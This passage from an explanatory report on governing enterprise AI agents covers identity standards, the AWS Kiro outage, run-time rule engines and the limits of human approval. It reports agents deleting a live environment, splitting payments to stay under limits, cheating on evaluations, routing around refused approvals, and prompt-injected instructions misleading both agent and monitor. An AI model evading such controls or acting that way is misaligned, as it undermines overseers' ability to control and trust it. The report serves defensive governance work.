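A clear log entry still doesn't show that anyone wanted the action. In describing government guidance that every agent should have a distinct identity, Enterprise Security Tech notes that a compromised agent with excessive permissions can approve payments while looking legitimate in the logs. The third entry in the table would have led an investigator straight to run 0932, but only the agent's stored memory would have shown that the false rule came from a different warehouse worker.

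Delegation also becomes harder to trace when agents pass work to one another. NHI Management Group's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* explains that OAuth can handle one party acting for another, but does not fully cover agent A delegating to agent B, which then calls agent C. The last system in the chain might log only C. One proposed remedy, Transaction Tokens, would carry the original authority from step to step and narrow it along the way. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may also act for several people in a single task. If the leave agent arranges a holiday swap between two employees, a token that identifies only one of them records half of the authority the agent needs.

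More detailed records reduce privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that services could use agents' identifiers to link one person's activities in different places. An agent's request can reveal more than a web visit does, such as the medical condition or job interview that prompted a flight booking. Flanagan adds that a service can often check that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. The wholesaler's leave system needs Reyes's name, but an outside travel site booking a hotel for Reyes's agent may need only proof that the company will pay.

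### Work on standards

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is working on this problem with published standards and commercially available products. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), proposes linking agents to specific users, logging agents' actions under the agents' own identities, and testing existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. It also lists SCIM, a standard for creating, updating and removing accounts across many systems, which could help organisations retire agents. The initial project covers agents inside organisations but excludes those from untrusted outside sources.

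The paper asked whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for a task, and how to bind it to a human identity. It drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has since published a summary of the comments, the August post on bad habits and an October post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In September NIST (2026) also finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. But the practice guide that would show companies a complete working set-up has not appeared, and NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's page, still lists it as soliciting comments. ("SI" is the same official term for AI that the OCC adopted.)

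NIST's August post gives good support to the view that existing practice is enough if people apply it. Shared logins, long-lived keys and overly broad access have troubled companies for decades, and many of the remedies already exist. The argument is weaker when one agent calls another. Flanagan reports that participants at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards, were still discussing the difference between the identity of a piece of software and that of one running copy. A company can use current standards to give the leave agent its own identity, but may have to write its own rules for what happens when that agent calls another.

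The choice of standard also has commercial consequences. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026) reviews more than 80 comments on a separate NIST inquiry into agent security. Many respondents wanted agents to have their own verifiable identities, and several promoted their own designs as the foundation. Wallsten and Lam doubt any one firm could dictate the result now, because the market is too fragmented, but they warn that whichever design NIST picks will become the default everyone else has to build against. Even a voluntary standard could become hard to refuse once courts treat it as the measure of reasonable care and insurers include it in their criteria.

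## Permissions and rules enforced while an agent runs

With a well-kept log, the wholesaler could have found out which agent changed Reyes's leave record, but only after the change. To prevent a bad action, a company has to restrict the agent's permissions beforehand or check each action against run-time rules before it takes effect. An outage at AWS shows what can happen when an agent has too much access.

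### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the AWS service that shows customers what they spend on cloud computing, failed for 13 hours in one of the company's two regions in mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a February 2026 Financial Times report on the outage, which cited four people familiar with it. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to the system, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment". According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers also made the changes without a second person's approval, which AWS would normally have required.

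Amazon attributes the outage to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls". It says a role (a set of permissions that a person or program can take on) was misconfigured, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same thing. It calls the interruption brief, without giving its length, and says no customer contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon also told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

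Neither side disputes that engineers were using Kiro, that Cost Explorer failed in one region, or that AWS later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. They disagree about the cause. Amazon calls the AI tool's involvement a coincidence, while a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". The newspaper also linked a second outage to another Amazon coding tool, Q Developer. Amazon said it was "entirely false" that a second event had affected AWS, but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. TechTarget noted that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a live environment.

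The agent's inherited permissions matter on either account. If Kiro made a bad decision, it could carry it out only because it had the engineer's access. If the fault was in the engineer's role, Kiro inherited that fault with the role's permissions. Companies often give employees more access than they need from day to day and trust them not to misuse it, but they don't have the same reason to trust an agent using an employee's login.

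Amazon is right that a person could have made the same mistake, and its main remedy, a second reviewer, is an old one that works for people too. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in live systems, with or without AI. But Amazon's point about Kiro's default setting is weaker, because users configure which actions Kiro may take without asking and can therefore remove the protection.

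### Giving an agent less access than its user

Least privilege often means giving an agent much less access than its user has. The company has to decide whether the agent can change data or only read it, whether it works on live systems or copies, how much it can spend, and how long its credentials last.

Many jobs need little more than read access. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent that investigates alarms for the team running Kiro's own service. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, and the team can require approval for the rest. When stalled responses set off an alarm early one Sunday morning, the agent added a diagnosis to the ticket in under 14 minutes, and an engineer read it and decided what to do. Reads are safe, as Somarouthu says, in that they don't break anything, but they can still expose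 confidential data that the agent might repeat later. Even a web search sends its search terms outside the company.

An agent's mistakes do much less damage when it works on a copy. In RedMonk's *Inside the AWS Agent Toolkit with Liam Greenamyre* (2026), Greenamyre, a product manager at AWS, recommends isolated development accounts as safe places for agents to work unattended. If Kiro had deleted an environment in such an account, customers wouldn't have noticed. AWS's access rules can also distinguish an agent's actions from a person's, so a company could let an engineer delete a live environment but refuse the same command from an agent using that engineer's login. This would directly address the problem of inherited permissions.

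A company may need to limit both what its agents spend on models and what payments they make. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reports that AWS has previewed dollar limits on what customers spend on models through Bedrock, its service for running them. Such a limit would stop an agent stuck in a loop from running up a huge bill. It would not stop an agent from paying the wrong supplier, so the company also needs a limit on payments.

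An agent can do a lot of damage even with a credential that lasts only ten minutes. Oswal and Cadeddu's control system therefore checks a kill switch on every request. Once an administrator turns the agent off, its next action fails even if its credential is still valid.

These restrictions are the most dependable controls a company has, but they can't tell a sensible payment from a foolish one.

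### One payment through a run-time rule

Suppose the wholesaler has an agent that pays invoices, and a rule that a person must approve any payment above $10,000. An invoice for $9,000 arrives. In a design like Oswal and Cadeddu's, the payment would go through these steps:

1. The model chooses the payment tool and fills in the supplier, the bank account and the amount. So far, the payment is only a proposal.
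2. The software around the model sends the proposal to a rule engine, a separate program that holds the company's rules. The engine takes the agent's identity from the credential that secured the connection. If it relied on a name written in the request, an agent could claim to be any other agent.
3. The engine confirms that nobody has switched the agent off and that the company has defined "pay a supplier" as an action. It then compares the amount with the limit.
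4. The amount is below $10,000, so the engine permits the payment and records its decision.
5. The software sends the payment.

The log entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and run | payments-agent, run 2210 |
| Proposed action | Pay $9,000 to Harlow Packaging for invoice 5518 |
| Rule applied | Approval limit for payments, version 4 |
| Decision | Permit |
| Link | A code calculated from the previous entry |

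If somebody alters an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, which makes the tampering visible. Oswal and Cadeddu admit that an operator with access to both the database and the signing key could rewrite the whole chain, but anyone who had exported an earlier copy could prove it. They also let customers verify exported records with an independent tool, so that nobody has to rely on the vendor's account of what its system blocked.

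When the engine refuses an undefined action, the log includes the names of the action's parameters but not their values, because nobody has decided which values are safe to store.

All this works only if the agent can't bypass the engine. In Oswal and Cadeddu's example, the engine sends its answer to the agent, which then proceeds or stops. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance voluntary if an agent can skip the check, and enforced if no action can take place without it. The wholesaler could enforce the check by keeping the payment system's password in the engine and not giving it to the agent. The wholesaler has fewer options for an agent that runs on a supplier's computers. If the supplier provides only logs, the wholesaler can find a forbidden payment afterwards but can't stop it.

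### Ten payments of $9,000

As written, the rule allowed the $9,000 payment, and it would allow nine more. A fraudster who knew the limit might send ten invoices for $9,000 each. An agent could also split payments without anyone intending fraud. If the engine blocked a $90,000 payment, the agent might try smaller amounts because its goal is to get the bill paid.

A rule on the running total closes this gap. It requires approval once the payments since the last approval would together exceed $10,000.

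| Payment | Total paid if permitted | Limit on each payment | Limit on the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, $9,000 | $9,000 | Permit | Permit |
| Second, $9,000 | $18,000 | Permit | Stop for approval |
| Tenth, $9,000 | $90,000 | Permit | Never reached without approval |

With the original rule, $90,000 leaves the company without anybody looking. With the new one, $9,000 does.

Somebody still has to decide which payments count toward the total. If the wholesaler pays 40 invoices a day of $2,000 each and the total covers all suppliers, a person will have to approve roughly every sixth payment. Separate totals for each supplier would let most of those payments through without approval, but a fraudster could then spread the invoices across ten supplier names. The total also has to carry over between tasks, or the agent could start a new task and pay another $9,000. If two agents can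 make payments, they need to share one total.

### Policies as functions of the path

Kaptein and colleagues give a general account of rules like this one. They define a policy as a function that takes four inputs and returns a number from 0 to 1:

π(A, P, s, Σ)

- A is the agent, including its registered purpose, owner and risk tier.
- P is the execution path so far. Each step in it has a type, an input and an output.
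- s is the action the agent now proposes, with its parameters. The result is unknown because the action hasn't happened.
- Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents, such as which of them have read confidential data.

The number is the probability that the action would violate the policy. For most practical rules it is 0 or 1. Kaptein and colleagues require that the same inputs always give the same number, so that an auditor can recalculate any past decision.

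An access list is a special case that ignores most of the inputs. It returns 0 if the type of action is on the agent's list and 1 if it isn't, whatever the parameters and whatever came before. The two payment rules use progressively more information:

- Limit on each payment: π = 1 if the amount in s is above $10,000 and nobody has approved it, otherwise π = 0.
- Limit on the running total: π = 1 if the amount in s plus the payments in P since the last approval is above $10,000, otherwise π = 0.

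If several agents can make payments, the record of earlier payments has to come from Σ instead of P. An access list can't express the running-total rule, because two identical payments can be treated differently depending on the payments that came before them. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never split a payment", isn't a policy in this sense. It makes a split payment less likely but doesn't block one that the agent proposes anyway.

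Some policies need only A, and the engine can check them once before a task starts. One such policy compares a digital fingerprint of the agent's current set-up with the one taken at registration. This catches the same changes as a nightly check of the register, but before the agent can act on them. Other policies return values between 0 and 1. A policy against leaks might divide the sensitivity level of the most confidential data the agent has read by the highest level on the company's scale. If the most confidential data it has read is level 3 on a five-level scale, an email to an outside address scores 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6.

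The engine combines the scores of all the policies that apply to an action:

v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − πₙ)

If the leak policy gives the email 0.6 and a policy on overlong tasks gives it 0.1, then v = 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64. The company sets thresholds on v that determine whether the engine lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent, for instance by adding a warning to the text it reads or asking a person to approve. Kaptein and colleagues treat v as the probability of at least one violation. This is correct only if the policies' violations are independent, but two policies against leaks would tend to be right or wrong together.

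The same scores can be used to limit risk across the whole organisation. The company sets a risk budget, B, and tries to get as much useful work as possible from its agents while keeping the sum of all current tasks' final-step scores at or below B on average. With B = 0.1, the company accepts an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. If it has 200 tasks under way and each has a final-step score of 0.001, the sum is 0.2, so it has to tighten its rules or run fewer tasks. The objective includes useful work because the company could otherwise bring the sum to zero by blocking everything.

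Companies can't rely on this arithmetic yet, though it is an attractive way to present agents to a risk committee. A score of 0.7 should mean that 70% of such actions turn out to be violations. Checking that requires a large number of past actions labelled as violations or not, and Kaptein and colleagues say that labelled records don't exist at that scale. The engine from their own company, Kyvvu, treats its scores as measures of severity instead of probabilities. Counting only the final step is also risky. An agent could send a doubtful email at step 3, with a score of 0.4, and finish by filing a harmless report. The budget would then leave out the email's risk unless the policies carry it forward.

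### Limits that adapt to behaviour

Someone has to expect split payments to write a running-total rule. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes adding controls that learn what normal behaviour looks like. Its system, RiskGate, estimates the probability that an action fits the agent's usual pattern, and allows the action only if that probability exceeds the estimated hidden risk by a safety margin. Hidden risk has three parts: how far the agent's recent behaviour has drifted from normal, how unevenly the system treats different groups of people, and whether the action completes a suspicious sequence.

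The paper's own payment example shows the limits of learning. Five transfers of $4,800 go to one account within half an hour, each just under a $5,000 approval limit. After four transfers, the drift measure has reached only about 2% of the level that would raise an alarm. The system instead catches the transfers with a fixed rule against three or more payments to one destination that are each below the limit but together reach it. The third transfer already meets that condition, yet in the example the system blocks the fifth, after $19,200 has gone. A running total checked against the $5,000 limit would have stopped the second transfer.

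The case for adaptive limits is stronger when no single rule describes the problem. In Marín and Chaudhary's other example, an agent handles 500 loan applications, 12% of them from a minority group. The system's block rate for that group rises from 12% towards 38%, while the rate for everyone else stays at 12%. RiskGate steps in at application 300, about 108 applications before a standard statistical test would have detected the difference. However, the bias comes from the part of RiskGate that learns its own thresholds, so RiskGate is correcting a problem that it created.

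RiskGate's automatic controller can tighten limits but never loosen them. This stops an attacker from gradually getting the system to relax its limits, but a person may have to step in when they become too strict. The component that learns thresholds, however, seems to favour looser limits. It counts a wrongly blocked action as twice as bad as a missed anomaly, although the paper also argues that missed fraud costs far more than a blocked legitimate payment.

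The three designs would treat the wholesaler's ten payments differently:

| Design | What a decision depends on | Ten payments of $9,000 to one supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Oswal and Cadeddu | The agent's proven identity and the details of one action | All pass, unless another program supplies the running total |
| Kaptein and colleagues | The execution path and facts shared between agents | The second stops, if somebody has written the rule |
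| Marín and Chaudhary | Normal behaviour and known suspicious sequences | The third meets the stated rule |

A company could combine these designs. Oswal and Cadeddu offer the most on proof of identity and trustworthy records, while Kaptein and colleagues offer the most on sequences of actions. Oswal and Cadeddu organise their design around five questions: whether the company knows the agent exists, what the agent is, whether it may take an action, what happened, and what the agent consists of.

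None of the three papers measures how many harmful actions its design stops or how much legitimate work it blocks. Marín and Chaudhary apply their equations to assumed figures. They also compare RiskGate with eleven documented agent failures and rate its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one, but these ratings are their own judgement, not test results. The case for run-time rules therefore rests mostly on logic, which is strong for simple rules. For example, a payment system that refuses a second $9,000 payment has prevented it. The logic is much weaker for risk scores and learned thresholds, because their value depends on their accuracy.

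*AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* (Millward, 2026) describes Greenlight, a commercial service that AWS began previewing in December. Customers write their policies in plain language, and Greenlight turns them into fixed rules. It then uses automated reasoning, a way of proving statements about rules mathematically, to find gaps and conflicts, including combinations of access that could allow an unintended action. This would be valuable for an agent with many tools, since nobody is going to check every pair of tools by hand. But the proofs cover only the rules as Greenlight has written them, so they can't show that the rules match what the company meant.

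*AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that Matt Garman, who runs AWS, argues for fixed rules because even tiny error rates add up over a long task. Rules limit what an agent can do when it goes wrong, but they don't make it more likely to finish the job correctly.

### Delay and wrongly blocked work

Every check adds a trip across the network, an evaluation of the rules and a write to the log before the agent can act. Kaptein and colleagues expect this delay to be small compared with the time the language model takes, because the engine can keep a short summary, such as the running total, instead of rereading the whole path. Oswal and Cadeddu warn that requests can queue in their system, because each log entry depends on the one before and the engine must sign them in order. The engine could answer first and sign a moment later, but somebody could then alter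 the record undetected in between. They think the security team should decide whether to accept that risk for the sake of speed.

Both papers say that agents should stop if they can't reach the rule engine, since they would otherwise act without any rules just when something had gone wrong. The wholesaler's agent would then be unable to pay any supplier until somebody restored the engine, so the engine has to be at least as reliable as the most important agent it controls.

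Setting up the controls also takes work. Oswal and Cadeddu found that a governed agent needs several times as much code as an ungoverned one, although later agents can reuse most of it. Their biggest obstacle to adoption has been the extra program that must run beside each agent to handle its credentials. They concede that their design is excessive for an agent that has a small, fixed set of actions, works entirely inside one organisation, and leaves a record that no outsider will ever need to trust. Simple checks in the agent's own software are enough for such an agent.

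The biggest drawback of runtime rules may be that they block legitimate work, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls a day and five of them are harmful. A set of rules that catches four of the five and wrongly blocks only 0.5% of the rest will block about 54 calls, about 50 of them harmless. Staff who have to sort through those 50 every day will soon want looser rules.

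Adding rules makes this worse. If an action scores 0.05 under each of ten policies, its combined score is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, which could be enough to stop it even though no single policy would have. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new rule in "flag-only" mode before turning it on. The engine records what the rule would have blocked but lets everything through, and the company compares the results with real work. This is sensible and takes little effort, though the rule doesn't protect the company during the trial.

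### Neglected rules and harms that no rule foresaw

Rules go out of date. A $10,000 limit that suited the wholesaler in January may be too low after prices rise, or too high once the agent starts dealing with hundreds of new suppliers. The engine will still enforce an outdated limit, so each rule needs an owner and a review date. The log also needs to record which version of a rule was in force for each decision, or nobody will be able to interpret old decisions.

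These controls can also fail without anyone noticing. Oswal and Cadeddu describe a component for verifying their log that showed a ready status for fifty days while verifying nothing. They also built a catalogue of alerts that no program evaluated. In both cases, the system treated the absence of an error as a sign of health. A company can guard against this by regularly attempting a harmless forbidden action, such as a $10,001 payment to a test account, and checking that the engine stops it.

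Refusing undefined actions gives some protection, but only against new types of action. An agent with permission to email customers can still send a correctly formatted email containing a false promise. The agent may also have changed in a way the rules don't cover. If an attacker replaces software the agent depends on, the agent can still prove its identity, request permitted actions and leave an accurate log. Editing the short description of a tool, which the model reads when it decides what to call, can also change the agent's behaviour. Oswal and Cadeddu include this problem in their design, but had not yet connected checks for it to their running system.

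An agent might also learn to stay just below the limits. In March 2026, Kaptein and colleagues assumed that current agents don't plan around the rules that govern them, but called this assumption fragile. Three months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often passed METR's tasks by cheating, which makes the assumption look more fragile. Cheating on a test differs from evading a payment rule, but in both cases the agent reaches its goal in a way its overseers meant to prevent.

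Agents that write code are the hardest to control with run-time rules. A script may perform fifty operations while the engine records only a single step called "run program", and one of those operations may contact another system directly. Kaptein and colleagues recommend that companies either bar high-risk agents from running code or confine the code to an isolated environment where the engine can check each operation. Ordinary permissions still help, because the system that receives a command can refuse it however the agent sends it. A role without permission to delete live environments would have stopped Kiro from deleting one, even through a script it had written.

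## Human approval and its limits

A company can't withhold every dangerous permission, because it wants some agents to pay bills and change records. For these actions, it can add approval points, where an agent must stop until a person agrees. AWS did this after the Kiro outage, requiring a second engineer's review for access to live systems. An approval point protects the company only if the person reads the request, understands it and is prepared to refuse, but recent studies suggest that people often approve without much thought.

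### Four levels of human involvement

In the May 2026 edition of its framework, the IMDA distinguishes four levels of human involvement. The wholesaler could have a task at each:

| Level | What the person does | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Approves every action | Changing suppliers' bank details |
| Agent and human collaborate | Approves significant steps, and can pause the agent or take over at any time | Merging duplicate customer records |
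| Agent operates, human approves | Approves only critical steps, or steps in after a failure | Paying invoices, with approval above $10,000 |
| Agent operates, human observes | Approves nothing, but may audit the work later | Answering questions from the staff handbook |

One agent can work at several levels, like the IT agent at the automation company Dayos. For a password reset, the agent proposes a fix and the employee confirms it or objects. The agent also records how it classified the request and how confident it was, so that a reviewer who samples its work can check these records. When a connection between two systems fails, the agent reads the logs, looks for the likely cause and writes a summary with a proposed repair for an engineer to approve. Dayos plans to reconsider some tasks it still keeps for people, such as software releases, as safeguards improve.

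The agent replaced a commercial ticketing system and saved Dayos $121,000 a year in licence fees. The IMDA gives no figures for the agent's mistakes, so the case is more useful as a model for dividing work than as evidence that the division is safe.

### Where to put approval points

For each action an agent can take, an organisation should ask how much harm a mistake would do, whether anyone could undo it, and whether its effects would reach outside the organisation. A single wrong entry in the leave system does little harm, the personnel department can correct it the next day, and no outsider will have relied on it. An email offering a customer a 40% discount needs more care even if the sum is small, because the customer may accept before anyone notices. The IMDA points out that even a change to internal data becomes hard to reverse once it leads to a contract or a sale. It also recommends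 human approval for unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple way to decide which actions need human approval. Software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends everything else to a person. An action that nobody anticipated is therefore reviewed before it goes ahead. However, a short low-risk list will produce many approval requests.

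The agent also has to request approval before it does anything irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls asking afterwards "notification rather than control". For example, if the wholesaler's purchasing agent emails a supplier to confirm an order and then asks a manager to approve the purchase order, the manager may be approving something the wholesaler has already agreed to buy.

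CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, requires approval for some types of action. By default, it can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them, run commands or fetch material from the web. Approval to edit files lapses at the end of the session. Users and organisations can loosen these settings for a prototype with no live passwords, or tighten them for a project that handles sensitive data.

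In Tencent's CodeBuddy, approval to edit files expires by default, but approval to run a command can be permanent. This seems backwards, because a command can do far more damage than an edit. Tencent partly makes up for this with monitoring. For example, if a developer has permanently approved a command that downloads documentation, and a later version of it also writes an unexpected file, CodeBuddy can prompt the developer for approval again.

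### What a usable request shows

Suppose the wholesaler's payments agent reaches its running-total limit on a second payment to Harlow Packaging. A poor request would show the name of the payment tool and two buttons. A usable one might look like this:

| Field | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay $9,000 to Harlow Packaging for invoice 5519 |
| Reason for stopping | Payments since the last approval would reach $18,000; the limit is $10,000 |
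| Evidence | Links to the invoice, purchase order and goods receipt in the accounting system |
| Warning | Harlow's bank details changed six days ago |
| If this is wrong | The bank may be unable to recover the money |
| Choices | Approve; change the amount; reject this payment; stop all payments to Harlow |

An approval request should describe what an action will do rather than just show the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. CodeBuddy adds plain-language explanations to complex commands, such as a note that a database backup will not modify the database. However,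 the explanation is worded as if the agent wrote it, and an agent that has misunderstood a command may also explain it wrongly.

For the same reason, the evidence should come from the accounting system, not from the agent's report of its own work. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use an agent to order food online. One participant read in the log that the agent had added three items to the basket and believed it, but the basket held only two.

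The choices an approver is given matter because a refusal can be ambiguous. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an interview with a programmer who had refused several requests from Codex. The agent stopped asking and tried another approach, and the programmer couldn't tell whether that approach respected the refusals. Approvers should be able to reject either a single action or the whole approach. For high-risk actions, the IMDA suggests that they give a written reason before approving or rejecting.

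### Ten hours of reviewing a day

Suppose a company runs 200 agents and each takes 50 actions a day, or 10,000 in total. If 2% of the actions need approval and each careful decision takes three minutes, reviewing them takes 10,000 × 0.02 × 3 = 600 minutes, or ten hours, a day.

| Share needing approval | Requests a day | Hours at three minutes each | Hours at eight seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|
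| 2% | 200 | 10 | 0.4 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 50 | 2.2 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 500 | 22 |

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants who had to decide on all 18 actions of a simulated assistant took 142 seconds on average, or about eight seconds per action. Those decisions were simpler than checking an invoice, but a person who worked at the same pace in a company could clear 200 requests in under half an hour. A manager who saw only the empty queue might wrongly conclude that the system was working.

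### How people approve in practice

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove that users are careless, because if 98 of every 100 requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 98. To measure how many bad requests users catch, someone has to insert requests that should be refused and count how many users reject.

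Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. It had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a test environment. At one point in each session, it changed the text of a permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

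The testers were not protecting their own code and had nothing at stake, so developers at work would probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check it had built. Low stakes don't explain why the testers got worse as the session went on, although those who clicked fastest may also have seen the most prompts.

Many working developers also report approving agents' actions without looking closely. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and reading secret files. They found that 64% often approved at least one type without looking closely. Among developers who carefully reviewed the agent's code, the figure was 61%. A company therefore can't assume that developers who review code carefully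 will also check actions carefully before approving them.

In the survey, 70% of developers who knew of a security incident or a worrying practice involving agents often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of other developers. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues allowed for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't explain the gap, and its respondents were not a representative sample, but it gives little support to the idea that warning staff about incidents will fix the problem.

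Some people also review permission requests less carefully over time. In a survey of 115 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them, and 33.6% said they had become less careful. Respondents may have underreported skimming and becoming less careful. However, 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges.

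As Claude Code's users gain experience, they rely less on approvals and more on interrupting the agent. Interrupting works well when an agent is heading in the wrong direction, but a user is unlikely to interrupt in time to stop a deletion that takes less than a second.

People outside the software industry face the same problem with everyday tasks. In Yan's experiment, seven of the 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who decided on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. Some were fairly innocent, such as calling the airport to confirm the flight, which 88% approved, and no real money was at stake. But 35% approved permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

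### When careful readers trust the machine

Tiredness is only part of the explanation. People who are paying attention can also show automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially one that has usually been right. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which established trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

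Other experiments find a smaller effect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts made 560 assessments of tissue samples with AI advice. They abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 38 cases, or 7%, and corrected a wrong judgement after correct advice in 29. Time pressure didn't make them abandon correct judgements more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs than when paid online workers judged matters they had no stake in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. An accounts clerk who knows the suppliers and will have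 to explain a bad payment is therefore probably a better approver than Anthropic's testers were.

Agents make approval harder because the approver often has to judge a long series of steps instead of one answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft Research, ran three studies of 12 people each. In the first, participants used an agent to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong result. The researchers later designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not improve meaningfully, and they were more confident when they missed an error. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

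Twelve people are too few for precise estimates. Even so, a company that redesigns its approval requests should test whether staff catch more mistakes with the new version, not just ask whether they like it.

### Four remedies

Asking less often is the obvious remedy, but fewer requests don't automatically get more attention. One group in Yan's experiment wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. They had also chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put most decisions off until later. (Yan assigned some of this group separately from the others, and 18 requests are too few to tire anyone much, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit over a full working day.)

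Asking for approval at better points looks more promising. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its requests for single permissions. Some of those rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but people evidently do engage with a plan. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also found that developers do much of their oversight before the agent acts, by setting limits and planning with it. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it, so irreversible steps still need their own approval or a rule that blocks them automatically.

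Companies can also audit the approvers. The IMDA recommends tracking how often they reject or change an action, how quickly they respond, and whose decisions differ sharply from everyone else's. Response time is probably the most useful measure, since nobody can check a purchase order, a goods receipt and a change of bank details in eight seconds. The rejection rate is harder to interpret. A reviewer who rejects 1% of requests may be careless or may be overseeing a good agent, and one whose manager wants a higher rate can reject a few harmless requests. Many teams would first have to start keeping records, because only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

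Planted test cases avoid the problem with rejection rates, because the company knows the right answer to each one. Suppose it adds two false requests a day to a reviewer's queue for 20 working days. If the reviewer catches 30 of the 40, the estimated detection rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 86%. The false requests must do nothing if approved and must look like real ones, or staff will learn to spot the tests. Anthropic's experiment shows that the method can expose inattention, but it tested each person only once, so it doesn't show whether regular tests would make people more attentive.

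The last remedy is to have a second AI read the requests first. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. People caught only six of the 116 it missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943, or 89.6%. In Yan's experiment, a model sorted the actions for one group of participants. It allowed eight that were part of the task and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven that were out of scope. Participants approved those seven 46% of the time. An AI can evidently find the requests that deserve attention, but people may still approve them too readily. The participants saw only the standard description of each action, and might have done better with an explanation of what was suspicious about it.

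Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, agrees that an automated check is better than constant approval but objects that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands. Willison wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and doubts that any such check could stop an attack in which a software package's instructions present a malicious download as a normal step before running tests. The same text might mislead both the agent and the model checking it.

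### Whether a person still needs to approve

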